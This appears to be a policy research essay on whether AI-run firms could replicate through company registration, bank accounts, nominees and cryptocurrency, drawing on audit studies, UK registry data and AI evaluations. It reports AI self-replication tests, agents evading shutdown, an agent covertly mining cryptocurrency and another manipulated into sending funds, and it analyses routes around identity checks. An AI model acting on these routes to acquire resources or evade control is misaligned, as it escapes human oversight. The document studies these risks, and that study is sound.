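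Findley and colleagues took the comparison as a sign that the rules had not improved practice in a decade and may even have become less effective. The results for offers without ID support that reading, but offers overall became slightly rarer, so Paul would have found it a little harder to get one. Neither trend deserves much weight, because the differences are small and the two pools of agents weren't the same. In both rounds, a determined applicant could get an offer with an afternoon of correspondence.

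Most of the agents' silence had nothing to do with suspicion, although an agent who suspects a customer may delete the email. After the first round, the researchers sent an innocuous message to the agents who had never answered, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers. More than nine in ten ignored that too. An applicant who gets no reply loses only the time needed to write to another agent, and software can write a hundred emails as easily as ten.

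### Where the agents were strict

Most emails to American agents went unanswered, but the agents who were willing to help usually asked for no identification. In the first round, 660 of 2,996 emails to the United States got a reply. The agents refused in 324 cases, asked for some identification in 62, and offered a company with no identification in 274, or about four in five of the cases where they were willing to help. Agents asked for certified documents in only ten replies in the whole American sample.

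Agents in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the most likely to offer an untraceable company. doola's conversational service forms its companies in Wyoming, and Crawford's assistant filed in Delaware. This fits the American sequence described earlier, in which formation agents add almost no checks of their own and a founder does not have to produce a human until the tax authority and the bank ask for one.

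Agents were more of an obstacle in tax havens, where a customer would have had to approach about 25 on average before one offered a company without ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 8 in rich ones. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), an audit of 1,639 incorporation firms in 176 countries, also found firms in rich countries less compliant than those in tax havens, but it is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same team.

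The researchers attribute the good results to regulation of the agents. A government can license formation agents, require them to collect identity documents, and inspect their files. Several countries that regulate agents had near-perfect records. Findley and colleagues also compared the first round with a database of financial-secrecy laws and found that countries with stricter laws tended to have more compliant agents. They call the relationship relatively strong, but the laws accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation between countries. The United States was the largest exception among the major financial centres, as its agents complied much less than its laws would suggest.

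A government that wanted formation agents to limit AI-run firms could copy Jersey. The United States would gain less from this than Jersey did, because founders there can form a company without an agent by filing the articles directly with the state.

The agents were also poor at noticing risk. Outside the separate American sample, they offered a company without ID in response to 8.7 per cent of the baseline emails and 8.9 per cent of those that hinted at corruption. Hinting at terrorist financing lowered the figure to 5.4 per cent. It also lowered the share of emails that led to any offer from 44 per cent to 32 per cent, mostly because fewer agents replied. Since obvious signs of corruption made so little difference, agents would probably not be more cautious with an applicant whose business was merely unusual.

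Citing the international rules didn't make agents noticeably stricter. In the United States, mentioning the IRS reduced offers without ID from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent of emails. The agents already had access to the rules, so the reminder probably worked because they had reason to fear the IRS as an enforcer. Offering extra money reduced the share of agents who asked for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent, but it didn't increase the share who asked for nothing.

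### Asking banks for an account

The researchers next tested banks. This time they formed twelve real companies instead of inventing customers, partly because lying to a bank can be a crime. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) lists New Zealand, Delaware, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan among the places where they registered the companies. They chose the places so that each company would suggest a different kind of risk. One of the researchers owned the companies, which offered the consulting that he actually did.

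For *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks, contacting each three times. The emails asked for an account that could send and receive international transfers, and for a list of the documents required. Each stated annual or project business of at least $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, with the amount assigned at random. The banks sent 3,532 replies, including refusals, a response rate of 22.7 per cent.

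The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results. The scholars expected banks to treat risky companies very differently from safe ones, but most of the differences were small or absent. Banks didn't respond to the size of the business at all. The 2021 draft calls them "remarkably insensitive to risk". The published study's abstract, which accompanies Findley, Nielson and Sharman's replication data, describes banks as moderately responsive to risk, with small effects. This milder wording is the safer guide because it came after peer review.

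Two kinds of email did make banks refuse more often. One came from a company in Pakistan, a country the researchers had chosen to signal a terrorism risk, and the other said that the owner would not reveal his identity. A memberless company, which has no owner to name, would look to a bank much like one whose owner refuses to be named, so an honest application from it would probably be refused more often than average. The second result is some evidence that asking for a human name has an effect, even at banks that don't look closely at much else.

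Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, suggest that banks follow "organizational scripts", standard procedures that staff apply to every corporate customer. Staff ask each company for the same documents, even if it comes from a high-risk country or has a large fortune. This explains the results better than greed does, because a bank driven by profit would have been keener on the company with $30 million.

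A fixed checklist makes it easier for a successor firm to open an account if its human registrant has genuine papers. The firm only has to supply what is on the list, without persuading anyone that its business makes sense. Fixed checklists also make the earlier assumption that banks decide independently more plausible. If banks barely distinguish between applicants at first contact, the answer depends mostly on which bank receives the email, and trying another bank should help about as much as the formula implies.

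Not every reply was an offer, so p for a single email to a bank was below 0.227. If every reply had been an offer and had led to an account, a firm that could approach only three banks would have succeeded about 54 per cent of the time, and the reproduction number in the earlier example, with five attempted successors per firm, would have been about 0.8. With ten banks, the chance of success would have been about 92 per cent and the reproduction number nearly 1.4. All these figures are upper limits, because some replies were not offers.

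Limiting the number of tries is difficult, however, because a shared list of refusals would omit banks that never reply. Before the experiment, about 75 per cent of the banks had ignored a harmless enquiry about whether they served international customers. An applicant ignored by twelve banks and refused by three would have made fifteen tries but have only three refusals on record. In the second round, about 63 per cent of the formation agents who replied made an offer. If banks that replied were equally willing, a rule barring applicants after three refusals would still let 95 per cent of them find a willing bank first.

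### Why an emailed offer is not an account

An offer by email does not guarantee a company or an account. The agent or bank may ask for more documents when the application arrives, or a compliance officer who never saw the first email may turn the customer down. In the first experiment, the researchers stopped before this stage by telling the agents that their needs had been met. Signing company papers in an invented name would have been a crime. BYU News confirms that the team completed no transactions.

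The chance of getting an account is the chance of being offered one multiplied by the chance of then passing the full review. If a bank offered accounts by email to 20 per cent of applicants and half of those applicants passed the review, p would be 0.10, as in the earlier example. The experiments do not show what proportion of applicants with offers pass the review. This is the largest gap in the evidence when applying it to AI-run firms, because a bank learns most about a business during the review.

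Testing banks by email may also make accounts look harder to get than they are. Many banks that ignore a message from an unknown foreign company would process an application from a domestic one through their websites. Meow's service takes applications through software, and the bank behind it has agreed in advance to consider them. An AI-run firm in Ohio would surely use a service like that before writing to a bank abroad. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about online applications, the channel that matters most for the agent-led companies of 2026.

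Some evidence from the later, banking stage is discouraging. Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 review by the British regulator, which found that more than half of the banks it examined had failed to carry out the extra checks required for customers they had already classed as high-risk. Some staff explained the lapses by saying that the customers were very nice. David Lewis, then executive secretary of FATF, said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate" and had become a box-ticking exercise. He had read many inspection reports, but he was plainly exaggerating. The review and Lewis's remark both concern financial crime, and a bank that overlooks the source of a customer's fortune might still notice that a company has no staff.

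Asking for a passport also doesn't ensure that the bank or agent gets the owner's. In about a third of the replies that requested identity documents, the bank or agent didn't specify that they had to be the owner's, so the representative who wrote the email could have sent their own. To meet such a request, an AI-run firm would only need to find someone with a valid passport, who wouldn't have to be its owner.

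### What Britain found when it checked its directors

Before Companies House began to check names, Britain's register was a common example of what happens without checks. Findley and colleagues mention an owner called Jesus Christ whose country of residence was Heaven, and another called Mr XXXXXX. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* argues that the comical names concealed a serious failure that helped fraudsters hide and helped corrupt officials buy property in London.

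ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that 88.1 per cent of companies had complied with compulsory identity verification by 11 November 2026, in its first year. People had verified their identity for 12.18 million appointments (roles as a director, owner or partnership member), or 83 per cent of those on the register, leaving about 2.5 million unverified. Much of the progress came after the end of June, when only 55 per cent of directors and 42 per cent of people with significant control had verified their identity, according to Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026).

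Verifying directors' identities on this scale is a large administrative achievement, and it makes invented directors much harder to sustain. But the official Companies House series measures how many appointments comply with the requirement, not whether the register correctly shows who controls each company. A nominee who verifies his own identity counts as compliant even though someone else controls the company.

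The checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, and Companies House identified 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. These numbers show that the old records contained many mistakes, but they don't give an error rate because they include only the mistakes that were found. Estimating one would require investigating who really controls each of a few hundred randomly chosen companies, which is slow and expensive.

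Companies House also says it took more than 138,000 actions against abuse between April and October 2026, affecting 73,000 companies and similar bodies. Its improved detection stopped more than 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to form a company. Those blocked attempts, across all industries, equal less than a tenth of the application software companies that founders registered in the first half of the year.

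A low number of blocked formations could mean that few suspicious people apply or that most of them get through. Calculating q, the share of attempts that succeed, requires knowing how many suspicious attempts the registrar stopped and how many it missed, which is harder to determine. The figures do show that a registry can refuse a company because it looks suspicious, not only because its form is incomplete. Ohio's law gives its registry no comparable role.

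Britain has also postponed one of the checks most relevant to software, a requirement that people who file documents on a company's behalf verify their identity. Mondaq's *Company Law* (2026) reports that Companies House has moved the start date from November 2026 to November 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an AI agent that files a British company's documents must name a verified director, but the person responsible for the filing need not have verified their identity.

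The United States has moved the other way, with the Treasury exempting American companies from reporting their owners. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later concluded that the Treasury had not taken steps to fill the resulting gaps. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2026) also reports that the American Bankers Association doesn't think banks can carry the burden alone. Bankers have an interest in saying so, but the email experiments suggest they are right.

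### People who lend their names

If it becomes harder to register companies in the names of invented people, real people who act as nominees will become more valuable. Formation agents already routinely sell nominees' services. Findley and colleagues write that a nominee may act for hundreds of companies without knowing what they do or who owns them.

Britain may soon be able to say how common such people are, because one aim of verification is to link several directorships to one person (Companies House, 2025). The published totals don't do this, since they count roles and not individuals, as Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* (2026) points out. Companies House estimated that six to seven million existing directors and owners had to verify their identity. The figures above imply about 14.7 million roles on the register, or a little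 over two per person, which is unremarkable because somebody who owns and directs a single company already has two. The average doesn't show the few people with hundreds of roles. A table of how many people hold ten, a hundred or a thousand roles would be more useful here than anything Companies House has released so far.

There is little evidence on what nominees earn. In the first experiment, two American agents quoted prices, both to the customer who seemed to be financing terrorism. One offered to form the company anonymously for an extra $25 and wanted no documents. The other replied abusively that he wouldn't consider the job for less than $5,000 a month, because somebody in Florida would have to put their name on the company and set up its bank accounts.

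These prices come from only two emails, and the second presumably included a premium for the risk of helping a terrorist. The $25 paid for keeping the owner's name from a state that had little interest in it, while the $5,000 a month was for a person who would deal with a bank. If even a tenth of the second price were typical, a successor firm would have to pay its registrant $500 a month, more than all its compulsory fees for the first year. A small translation business could just about afford that, but a parent that wanted fifty successors would need $25,000 a month.

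The penalties so far are light. The Insolvency Service won its first convictions for acting as an unverified director on 16 September 2026. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) describes the three defendants, whom magistrates fined between £80 and £307, plus costs and a surcharge. Two had signed accounts or taken part in decisions before verifying their identities. The third, Marc Dillon, had verified his own identity but had let an unverified fellow director continue to act. Courts have also convicted 131 defendants of failing to file the annual confirmation statement in cases where unverified identity made the offence worse. Their fines averaged £250.

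The three directors were late with a formality, for which small fines seem about right, and none had fronted for somebody else. The cases therefore don't show how a court would treat Paul, who would have verified his identity on time and broken a different rule, if any. They suggest that prosecutors can easily catch a person who skips the check but would find it much harder to catch one who passes it on another's behalf.

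Dillon's conviction may be the most useful precedent of the three. He was responsible for ensuring that another board member complied. A legislature could extend that responsibility by making every registrant answerable for knowing who, or what, runs the company. People like Paul would then take on a real risk, and most of them would want a higher fee.

### AI systems at identity checks

Some AI-run firms might try to have software pass the identity check instead of a person. RepliBench (2025), the best-known test of this, comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems. It measures the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself and keep the copies running, such as obtaining money and computing power. The institute tested five leading models on 20 families of tasks. The models did well on many of the technical steps, such as renting computers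 from a cloud provider, but struggled with know-your-customer checks.

The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 families when the institute allowed it ten attempts at each task. Even a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts has about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Success within ten attempts is a sensible measure for a task such as writing a program, where a failed attempt does little harm. But a bank that catches a forged passport may close the application, report the applicant and warn others, so a firm could not count on getting ten attempts.

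The models in that test date from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to what later models can do. In a December 2025 report on trends, the institute said success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. These rates are averages over many skills in simplified settings and don't measure how often a model would pass a real bank's check. The institute thought attempts at self-replication were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at the time.

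Official warnings point to a more immediate danger from people who use AI. In November 2024 FinCEN alerted banks that their reports of suspected deepfakes, including forged identity documents, had increased since 2023. Banks can report only the cases they notice, so these reports, like the British count of blocked formations, can't show how many forgeries got through. But they weaken the assumption that a passport picture and a selfie prove a person is behind a company. If software could reliably produce both, a limit on firms per verified human would stop working, because the number of apparent humans would be unlimited.

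An AI-run firm with a real person as its registrant wouldn't need any of this, because that person could do the identity check, as Crawford did in his walkthrough. For such a firm, tests should measure how easily it can recruit people and whether a bank would reject it after reviewing the business. Neither RepliBench nor the email experiments measured either, and none of this research observed one AI-run firm trying to found another.

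The bank experiment's method would suit the second question well. Researchers could form twenty ordinary companies with real owners and real revenue, leave the daily decisions to AI agents, and apply for accounts at several hundred banks. Half of the applications, chosen at random, would state that software runs the business, and the other half would answer only what the bank asked. The researchers would have to complete the applications instead of stopping at the first reply. They could then compare approval rates to see whether banks object to AI management, and count how many banks asked about management to see whether they could find out.

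## Whether AI-run firms could multiply without new companies or bank accounts

An AI-run firm rejected by a bank may still operate without registering a company or opening a bank account, and may start successors that do the same. The earlier calculations left out this possibility because they counted every refused attempt as a failure.

Sceptics can build a strong case on that omission. An AI-run translation agency needs prompts, computing power and customers who pay. A company protects the owner's savings and makes it easier to hold money, but the agency can translate documents without one. If a government made companies hard to obtain, the same agents could work under some other arrangement, and officials would know less about them than when the firms filed articles of incorporation in Ohio. On this view, control over registration moves AI-run activity elsewhere and hardly reduces it.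 One good alternative would be enough, because a firm that found it could pass it on to its successors.

How good the alternatives are depends on what a firm gives up by using them.

| Alternative | Limited liability | Enforceable contracts | Cards and payroll | Rented computing | Ordinary money | Who checks identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company and no person behind the business | No | No | No | Only from sellers who don't ask for a legal customer | No | Nobody, but most services are closed to it |
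| Cryptocurrency in a self-held wallet | None from the wallet | Only terms that software can enforce | Rarely | From sellers who accept it | Through an exchange | The exchange |
| Growth inside one company | Yes, with all assets at risk together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The bank, at the first account |
| Buying an existing company | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | The bank, if it learns of the sale, and in Britain the registry's identity check |
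| A willing person's accounts | No | Yes, in that person's name | Yes | Yes | Yes | The person's bank and payment provider |

### Trading with no legal entity

Whoever is behind an unregistered business is normally personally responsible for it, but an AI system that works for nobody has no such person. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a separate financial system for AI agents, says that these agents cannot use ordinary financial services or make binding agreements unless a legal entity sponsors them. Governments show little sign of changing this. The European Union has withdrawn both a proposal for "electronic personhood" and a draft directive on AI liability, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

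Such a business could still sell anything that customers pay for in advance. It couldn't sue a customer, hire staff or sign a lease. Careful customers would stay away or pay less, because they couldn't sue the business if it cheated them.

Software can replace some of what a court does. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds a payment and releases it when a condition is met, so neither side has to trust the other. This works well if a program can verify the delivery, as with a data file of a known format, but badly for a translation, because somebody has to judge its quality. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the component that brings outside information into a smart contract can prove where the information came from, but not that it is correct.

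### Cryptocurrency in an agent's own wallet

Anyone who holds the secret keys to a cryptocurrency wallet can send money from it without a bank's permission, and software can hold keys as easily as a person can. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that this removes the control governments have over ordinary money. Banks can monitor accounts, halt payments and freeze funds, but generally no single body can do so on a blockchain, where the addresses that send and receive money don't carry anyone's name. They think access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, because an AI system that can get cryptocurrency can use it to buy almost anything else.

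Agents have held large sums. Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an agent that received a wallet containing a novelty token called GOAT and promoted it until the holding was worth more than $1 million. They also describe AIxbt, which sent an attacker $100,000 in cryptocurrency after he fed it malicious commands. A third agent, Lobstar Wilde, tried to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000.

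Blockchains record transfers publicly, so these cases are easier to check than most claims about autonomous agents, although the record doesn't show whether a program or a person chose to make a transfer. Two of the three cases involved losing money through payments that a bank might have stopped or reversed, but nobody can reverse a transfer on a blockchain. An AI-run firm that keeps its money on a blockchain avoids a bank's checks but also gives up the bank's protection, so one mistake can end the firm before it founds another.

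Announcements by companies that sell services to agents need more caution. Bank of Bots, an American start-up, said in 2026 that it had made the world's first loan to an AI agent. According to the company's account, reported by the payments news site The Paypers, the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own digital key, received the money in a wallet it controlled and was to manage the repayments. But its human operator had completed the know-your-customer check, so the lender knew of a person behind the borrower, much as Grasshopper Bank knew of Crawford. The report gives no loan amount, and it appeared before anyone could know whether the agent would repay.

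The developer Sigil Wen claimed to have built the first AI that replicates itself and earns the money to keep running. It pays for its computing from a wallet and must earn more if the money runs out. When Blockworks' *Thursday links* reported on it, the wallet held 42.17 USDC (a digital token worth one dollar), less than half the fee for registering one company in Ohio.

A wallet also gives an agent less independence than its promoters suggest. Allen and colleagues distinguish automation, in which software pays without waiting for a person's approval, from autonomy in the sense of resistance to shutdown. A wallet provides only automation, because the operator can still switch off the servers or the model. Juels worked on both papers, so this caution comes from someone who takes the danger seriously. Marino and Juels note that developers can now run agents on decentralised networks of computers,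 which would make the agents harder to switch off, but somebody still has to pay the owners of those computers.

### How much agents spend this way

Most of the best data concerns x402, a standard that lets a program pay for a web service as part of its request. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, analysed about $52.7 million in x402 payments since May 2025 for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain monitoring. He removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, about half the total.

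Hodge then asked how much of that money came from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts, which leave identical records. A loose test counted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have either joined a public register of agents or bought from more than one seller. Over some sixteen months, the loose test attributed 7.5 per cent of the money to agents, or roughly $1.9 million, and the strict test 0.6 per cent, or roughly $150,000. His estimate of agents' current spending, about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, is less than the $40,000 a month that the invented translation agency in the earlier example took in by itself.

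These figures could be too low, because an agent that buys one service at a fixed price looks like a script in both tests, and agents may pay by methods other than x402. Even so, the estimate would have to be hundreds of times too low before this looked like an economy that could support many firms.

Cryptocurrency's one real advantage is that stablecoins suit programs that buy data or computing from one another in small amounts. Visa, which paid for a study of the subject, counted $15 million in x402 payments across 109.6 million transactions up to April 2026, excluding test activity. The average payment was 14 cents, which a fixed card fee could easily exceed. Visa expects cards to remain the better fit for consumer-sized purchases. It has a commercial interest in that view, but a customer spending $20 on a translation does usually have a card and may well have no cryptocurrency.

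### Where identity checks and freezes still apply

In Hodge's data, 99.6 per cent of x402 payments by value are in USDC, a stablecoin. This matters for Marino and Juels's argument because Circle, the company that issues USDC, can freeze tokens in anyone's wallet. Tether, the other large stablecoin issuer, can do the same, and according to Allen and colleagues, both companies do so when sanctions authorities ask. Agents could use a cryptocurrency without an issuer, such as bitcoin, but its value swings from week to week, and their suppliers mostly set prices in dollars.

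A stablecoin issuer's power to freeze wallets is useful only once someone has identified a wallet as a problem. Marino and Juels acknowledge this power but note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers. A firm that looked harmless would give an issuer no reason to act, even if it were founding its tenth successor.

In April 2026 FinCEN and OFAC (2026), the US Treasury's financial-crime and sanctions offices, proposed tightening American rules by treating licensed stablecoin issuers as financial institutions under the law that governs banks' checks. Issuers would have to be able to block, freeze and reject prohibited transactions, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. The proposal left out customer identification, which regulators took up separately in June, according to Sidley's *FinCEN, Office of Foreign Assets Control Propose Anti-Money-Laundering Program and Sanctions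 Requirements*. The April rules would take effect twelve months after the Treasury issued a final version, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. Since comments closed on 9 June 2026, the rules could take effect in mid-2027 at the earliest.

Identity checks by token issuers would miss many AI-run firms, because issuers check only those who buy tokens from them or redeem tokens for dollars. A firm that earns tokens from its own customers and spends them on computing may never deal with the issuer.

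Such a firm could avoid exchanges too. FinCEN's 2013 guidance applied the rules for money transmitters to businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency, but not to people who merely use it. Allen and colleagues conclude that regulation applies mainly where people convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money. Two agents that pay each other in cryptocurrency from their own wallets don't make that conversion.

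A firm that has to pay rent, wages or taxes in dollars needs an exchange to convert its cryptocurrency, and regulated exchanges identify their customers. Companies that hold keys for their customers often have to identify them too. Enforcement varies a good deal between countries, so these checks are unreliable in the same way as the formation agents' were. They still make a self-held wallet a poor substitute for a bank account in any business with employees or premises.

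Rented computing is a weaker point of control, because the American rules on cloud customers don't cover small domestic customers and people can rent chips from each other through decentralised marketplaces. Allen and colleagues think small jobs, such as running a finished model, are likely to be cheaper on these marketplaces than at a large cloud provider. A firm that sold a purely digital service to other programs, took payment in stablecoins and spent it all on computing could in principle operate for a long time without facing an identity check. The sceptics are right about such a firm, but it would be confined to a market that is currently tiny.

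### Growing, buying and borrowing

The other alternatives use the ordinary legal and banking system without adding a company to it.

The easiest option for an AI-run firm is to expand the company it already has. With one bank account, it can open a patent-translation department and then a legal one without anyone's permission, and it keeps its limited liability, contracts, staff and card payments. This alone means that controls on new companies will not limit the total amount of work that AI systems do in business.

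A firm that adds departments is growing rather than reproducing, however, and authorities can control it much more easily than a thousand independent firms. One owner can close all the departments, and one court order or frozen account can stop them. The departments also share their risks, so if the legal department loses a large lawsuit, the firm loses its money for patents too. Operators who wanted to avoid that would have to form separate companies, which would again require registration and bank checks. A rule that pushed AI-run activity into fewer, larger companies might therefore achieve much of what its supporters wanted, though it would not limit the power of a very large company.

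Buying an existing company and putting agents in charge raises the number of AI-run firms without adding a company. If the translation agency's owner does this with a small accounting business, the business keeps its name, contracts and customers, and perhaps its bank account. But the buyer has to find a seller and pay what the business is worth, which will usually be far more than Ohio's $99 registration fee. The business may also have undisclosed debts. An empty company costs less, but it has no customers and may not have a bank account.

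Buying an existing company still requires a legal buyer, either a person or another company. Britain's identity checks also apply to the new director and controlling owner, and an American bank that learned of the sale would have to identify the owners again. Until then, its records name the previous owner. People could therefore get around any limit on firms per person by buying companies, unless the law also counts the companies they acquire.

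Finally, a willing person can trade in their own name and let agents do the work. Suppose Paul does this. His bank identified him when he opened his account, he can take card payments, and customers can enforce contracts against him. But he has no limited liability, so he may lose his house if the agents make a ruinous mistake. He also legally owns the money and controls it, so he can take it for himself.

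The number of willing people still limits growth under this arrangement, as it does under nominee ownership. The limit may be tighter here, because a person who faces unlimited debts should want more money than one who only lends a name to a company. Paul could let agents run several businesses through his accounts, but then all of them would depend on his honesty and on his bank's willingness to keep the accounts open.

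### AI systems that take money and computing without permission

AI systems might also multiply without forming anything a customer would recognise as a firm. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described this possibility in 2024 and called it "rogue replication". The term referred to agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists what an agent would have to do: earn money, obtain computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when somebody interferes.

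At that time, the abilities needed for replication seemed some way off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites METR's finding that GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks about 2 hours 17 minutes long, and says replication would need a model that could manage tasks lasting weeks. By the same measure, METR put a newer model at 16 hours or more by May 2026, and its tests can't reliably measure beyond 16 hours.

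AI companies meanwhile gave the danger less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. It is hard to tell from these changes how the companies judge the danger, because they may have decided that other thresholds would cover it.

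Test evidence is also mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which showed the steep rise in replication scores described earlier, found no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* notes that models struggled in particular to gain and keep access to new computing. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still considered replication onto outside infrastructure out of reach, partly because of identity checks, but they relied on tests of models from 2025. Air and colleagues had already reported models copying themselves onto other computers in a laboratory, though the researchers had deliberately left those computers vulnerable.

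Some newer findings concern AI systems that take resources without copying themselves. Marino and Juels mention an agent at Alibaba that opened hidden network connections and mined cryptocurrency without being told to. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, METR concluded in 2026 that models could start small unauthorised deployments inside each of the four AI companies it studied.

An AI system that steals its computing power doesn't need a company, a bank account or even much money, so registries and banks can't stop it. Cloud companies and security teams have to do that. But an ordinary business, such as a translation agency, would struggle to run on stolen computing power, because if its customers can find it, so can the people it stole from. Rogue replication is therefore a good reason not to rely on company registration for AI safety in general, but a much weaker reason to think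 that ordinary AI-run firms would stop registering.

### How good an alternative has to be

Supporters of the checks can accept that refused firms will look for alternatives and still argue that the checks lower the reproduction number (R) if those alternatives cost more or keep firms small.

The earlier formula, R = a × q × s (attempts, chance of admission, chance of survival), can be extended to test this. Suppose that every refused successor goes ahead outside the system. Let t be the chance that a firm outside survives to found others, and b the number of successors it then attempts, each of which tries the banks first. The reproduction number for the whole population is:

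R = (a × q × s) + (b × (1 − q) × t)

In the example where each firm could try three banks, a was 5, q was 0.27 and s was 0.3, so the first part is about 0.41. If firms outside did just as well as registered ones, with b = 5 and t = 0.3, the second part would be about 1.09 and R would be 1.5, the same as with no checks at all, as the sceptics claim.

Suppose that unregistered firms survive only a third as often as registered ones, so t = 0.1. R falls to about 0.77 and the population shrinks. It also shrinks if they survive as often as registered firms but can fund only two successors each, which gives an R of about 0.84. With these values, even if every refused firm carries on, R passes 1 only if b × t is more than about 0.81, compared with 1.5 for a × s. Unregistered firms would therefore have to be more than half as prolific as registered ones.

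If the gatekeepers refused everybody, q would be zero and R would equal b × t. Stricter checks cannot push R below that figure as long as firms outside are less prolific than registered ones. If b × t exceeded 1, AI-run firms could multiply without bank accounts, and stricter bank checks would not stop them but would still affect honest applicants.

The product b × t could also rise over time. Traits that help a firm operate without a bank would spread among firms that banks refuse, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts a similar pressure favouring copies that earn more efficiently and resist interference. A cheaper way for the public to pay in stablecoins would also raise b × t, even if the firms didn't change.

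Nobody knows the present value, but the small sums in Hodge's data suggest that it is low for firms that use only cryptocurrency. Those sums are no guide to the value for people like Paul, whose agents would trade through ordinary accounts in his name.

### What would show whether substitution is large

Nobody seems to have published data on what AI-run firms do after a bank refuses them. The most direct way to get some would be to follow up with the refused firms, which researchers could do as an added step in the proposed experiment with AI-managed companies. After a year, they would record whether each refused firm had closed, found another bank, moved into an existing company, switched to cryptocurrency or begun trading through its owner's personal account. They would also need its revenue and the number of firms it had since founded, because b and t depend on those as well as on whether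 it was still open.

A change in the rules, such as Britain's postponed identity check on people who file documents for companies, could provide a second test. If fewer new software companies were registered once the check began, while the number of sole traders in the same industry, sales of existing companies and payments to agents' wallets all rose, the likely explanation would be that people were using these alternatives instead of registering new companies. A comparison with a country that had a similar software industry and kept its old rules would make the test much more convincing.

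Blockchain data could show whether wallets reproduce. An analyst might look for a wallet that funds new wallets, which later fund others, with each paying for its own computing. Hodge's difficulty would remain, because a person moving savings between accounts can produce the same pattern, and most agents' owners haven't registered their addresses.

Companies that sell access to AI models have the best evidence, because they know whether a customer is a company or an individual, how it pays and how much work its agents do. If a few large providers published these totals each quarter, a tightening of bank checks in one country would show up as a fall in use by small companies there, and perhaps a rise in use by individuals. If the rise were nearly as large as the fall, and the individuals' agents went on to start further businesses at the same rate, the sceptics would be right that AI-run firms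 can multiply without new companies or bank accounts.
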